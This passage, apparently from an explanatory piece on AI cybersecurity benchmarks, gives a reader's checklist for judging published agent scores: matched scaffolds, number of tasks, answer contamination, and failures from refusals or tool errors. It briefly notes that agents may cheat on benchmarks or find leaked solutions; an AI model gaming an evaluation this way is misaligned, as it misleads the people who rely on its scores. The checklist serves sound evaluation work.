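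CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing on which tools agents may use in each benchmark. A reader who sees only the published scores can check the following:

- **Same test:** Did both models face the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget? OpenAI's change of method in 2024 raised o1-preview's collegiate score from 0% to 25%.
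- **Number of tasks:** How many tasks lie behind the percentage, and is it pass@1 or the best of many attempts?
- **Source of the answers:** Could the agent have found or remembered the solutions, and did the testers check?
- **Successes:** Did anyone read the successful runs, and how did the testers count cheating?
- **Failures:** How many came from refusals, faulty tool calls or a spending limit?
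- **Room to improve:** Was the older model already close to the maximum score?
- **Help from the set-up:** Did the agent know its target, know that a flaw existed or start inside the network? Was anyone defending it?
- **Cause:** If the report credits reasoning, did the testers change only the reasoning, or also the base model, the tool training and the number of tokens?
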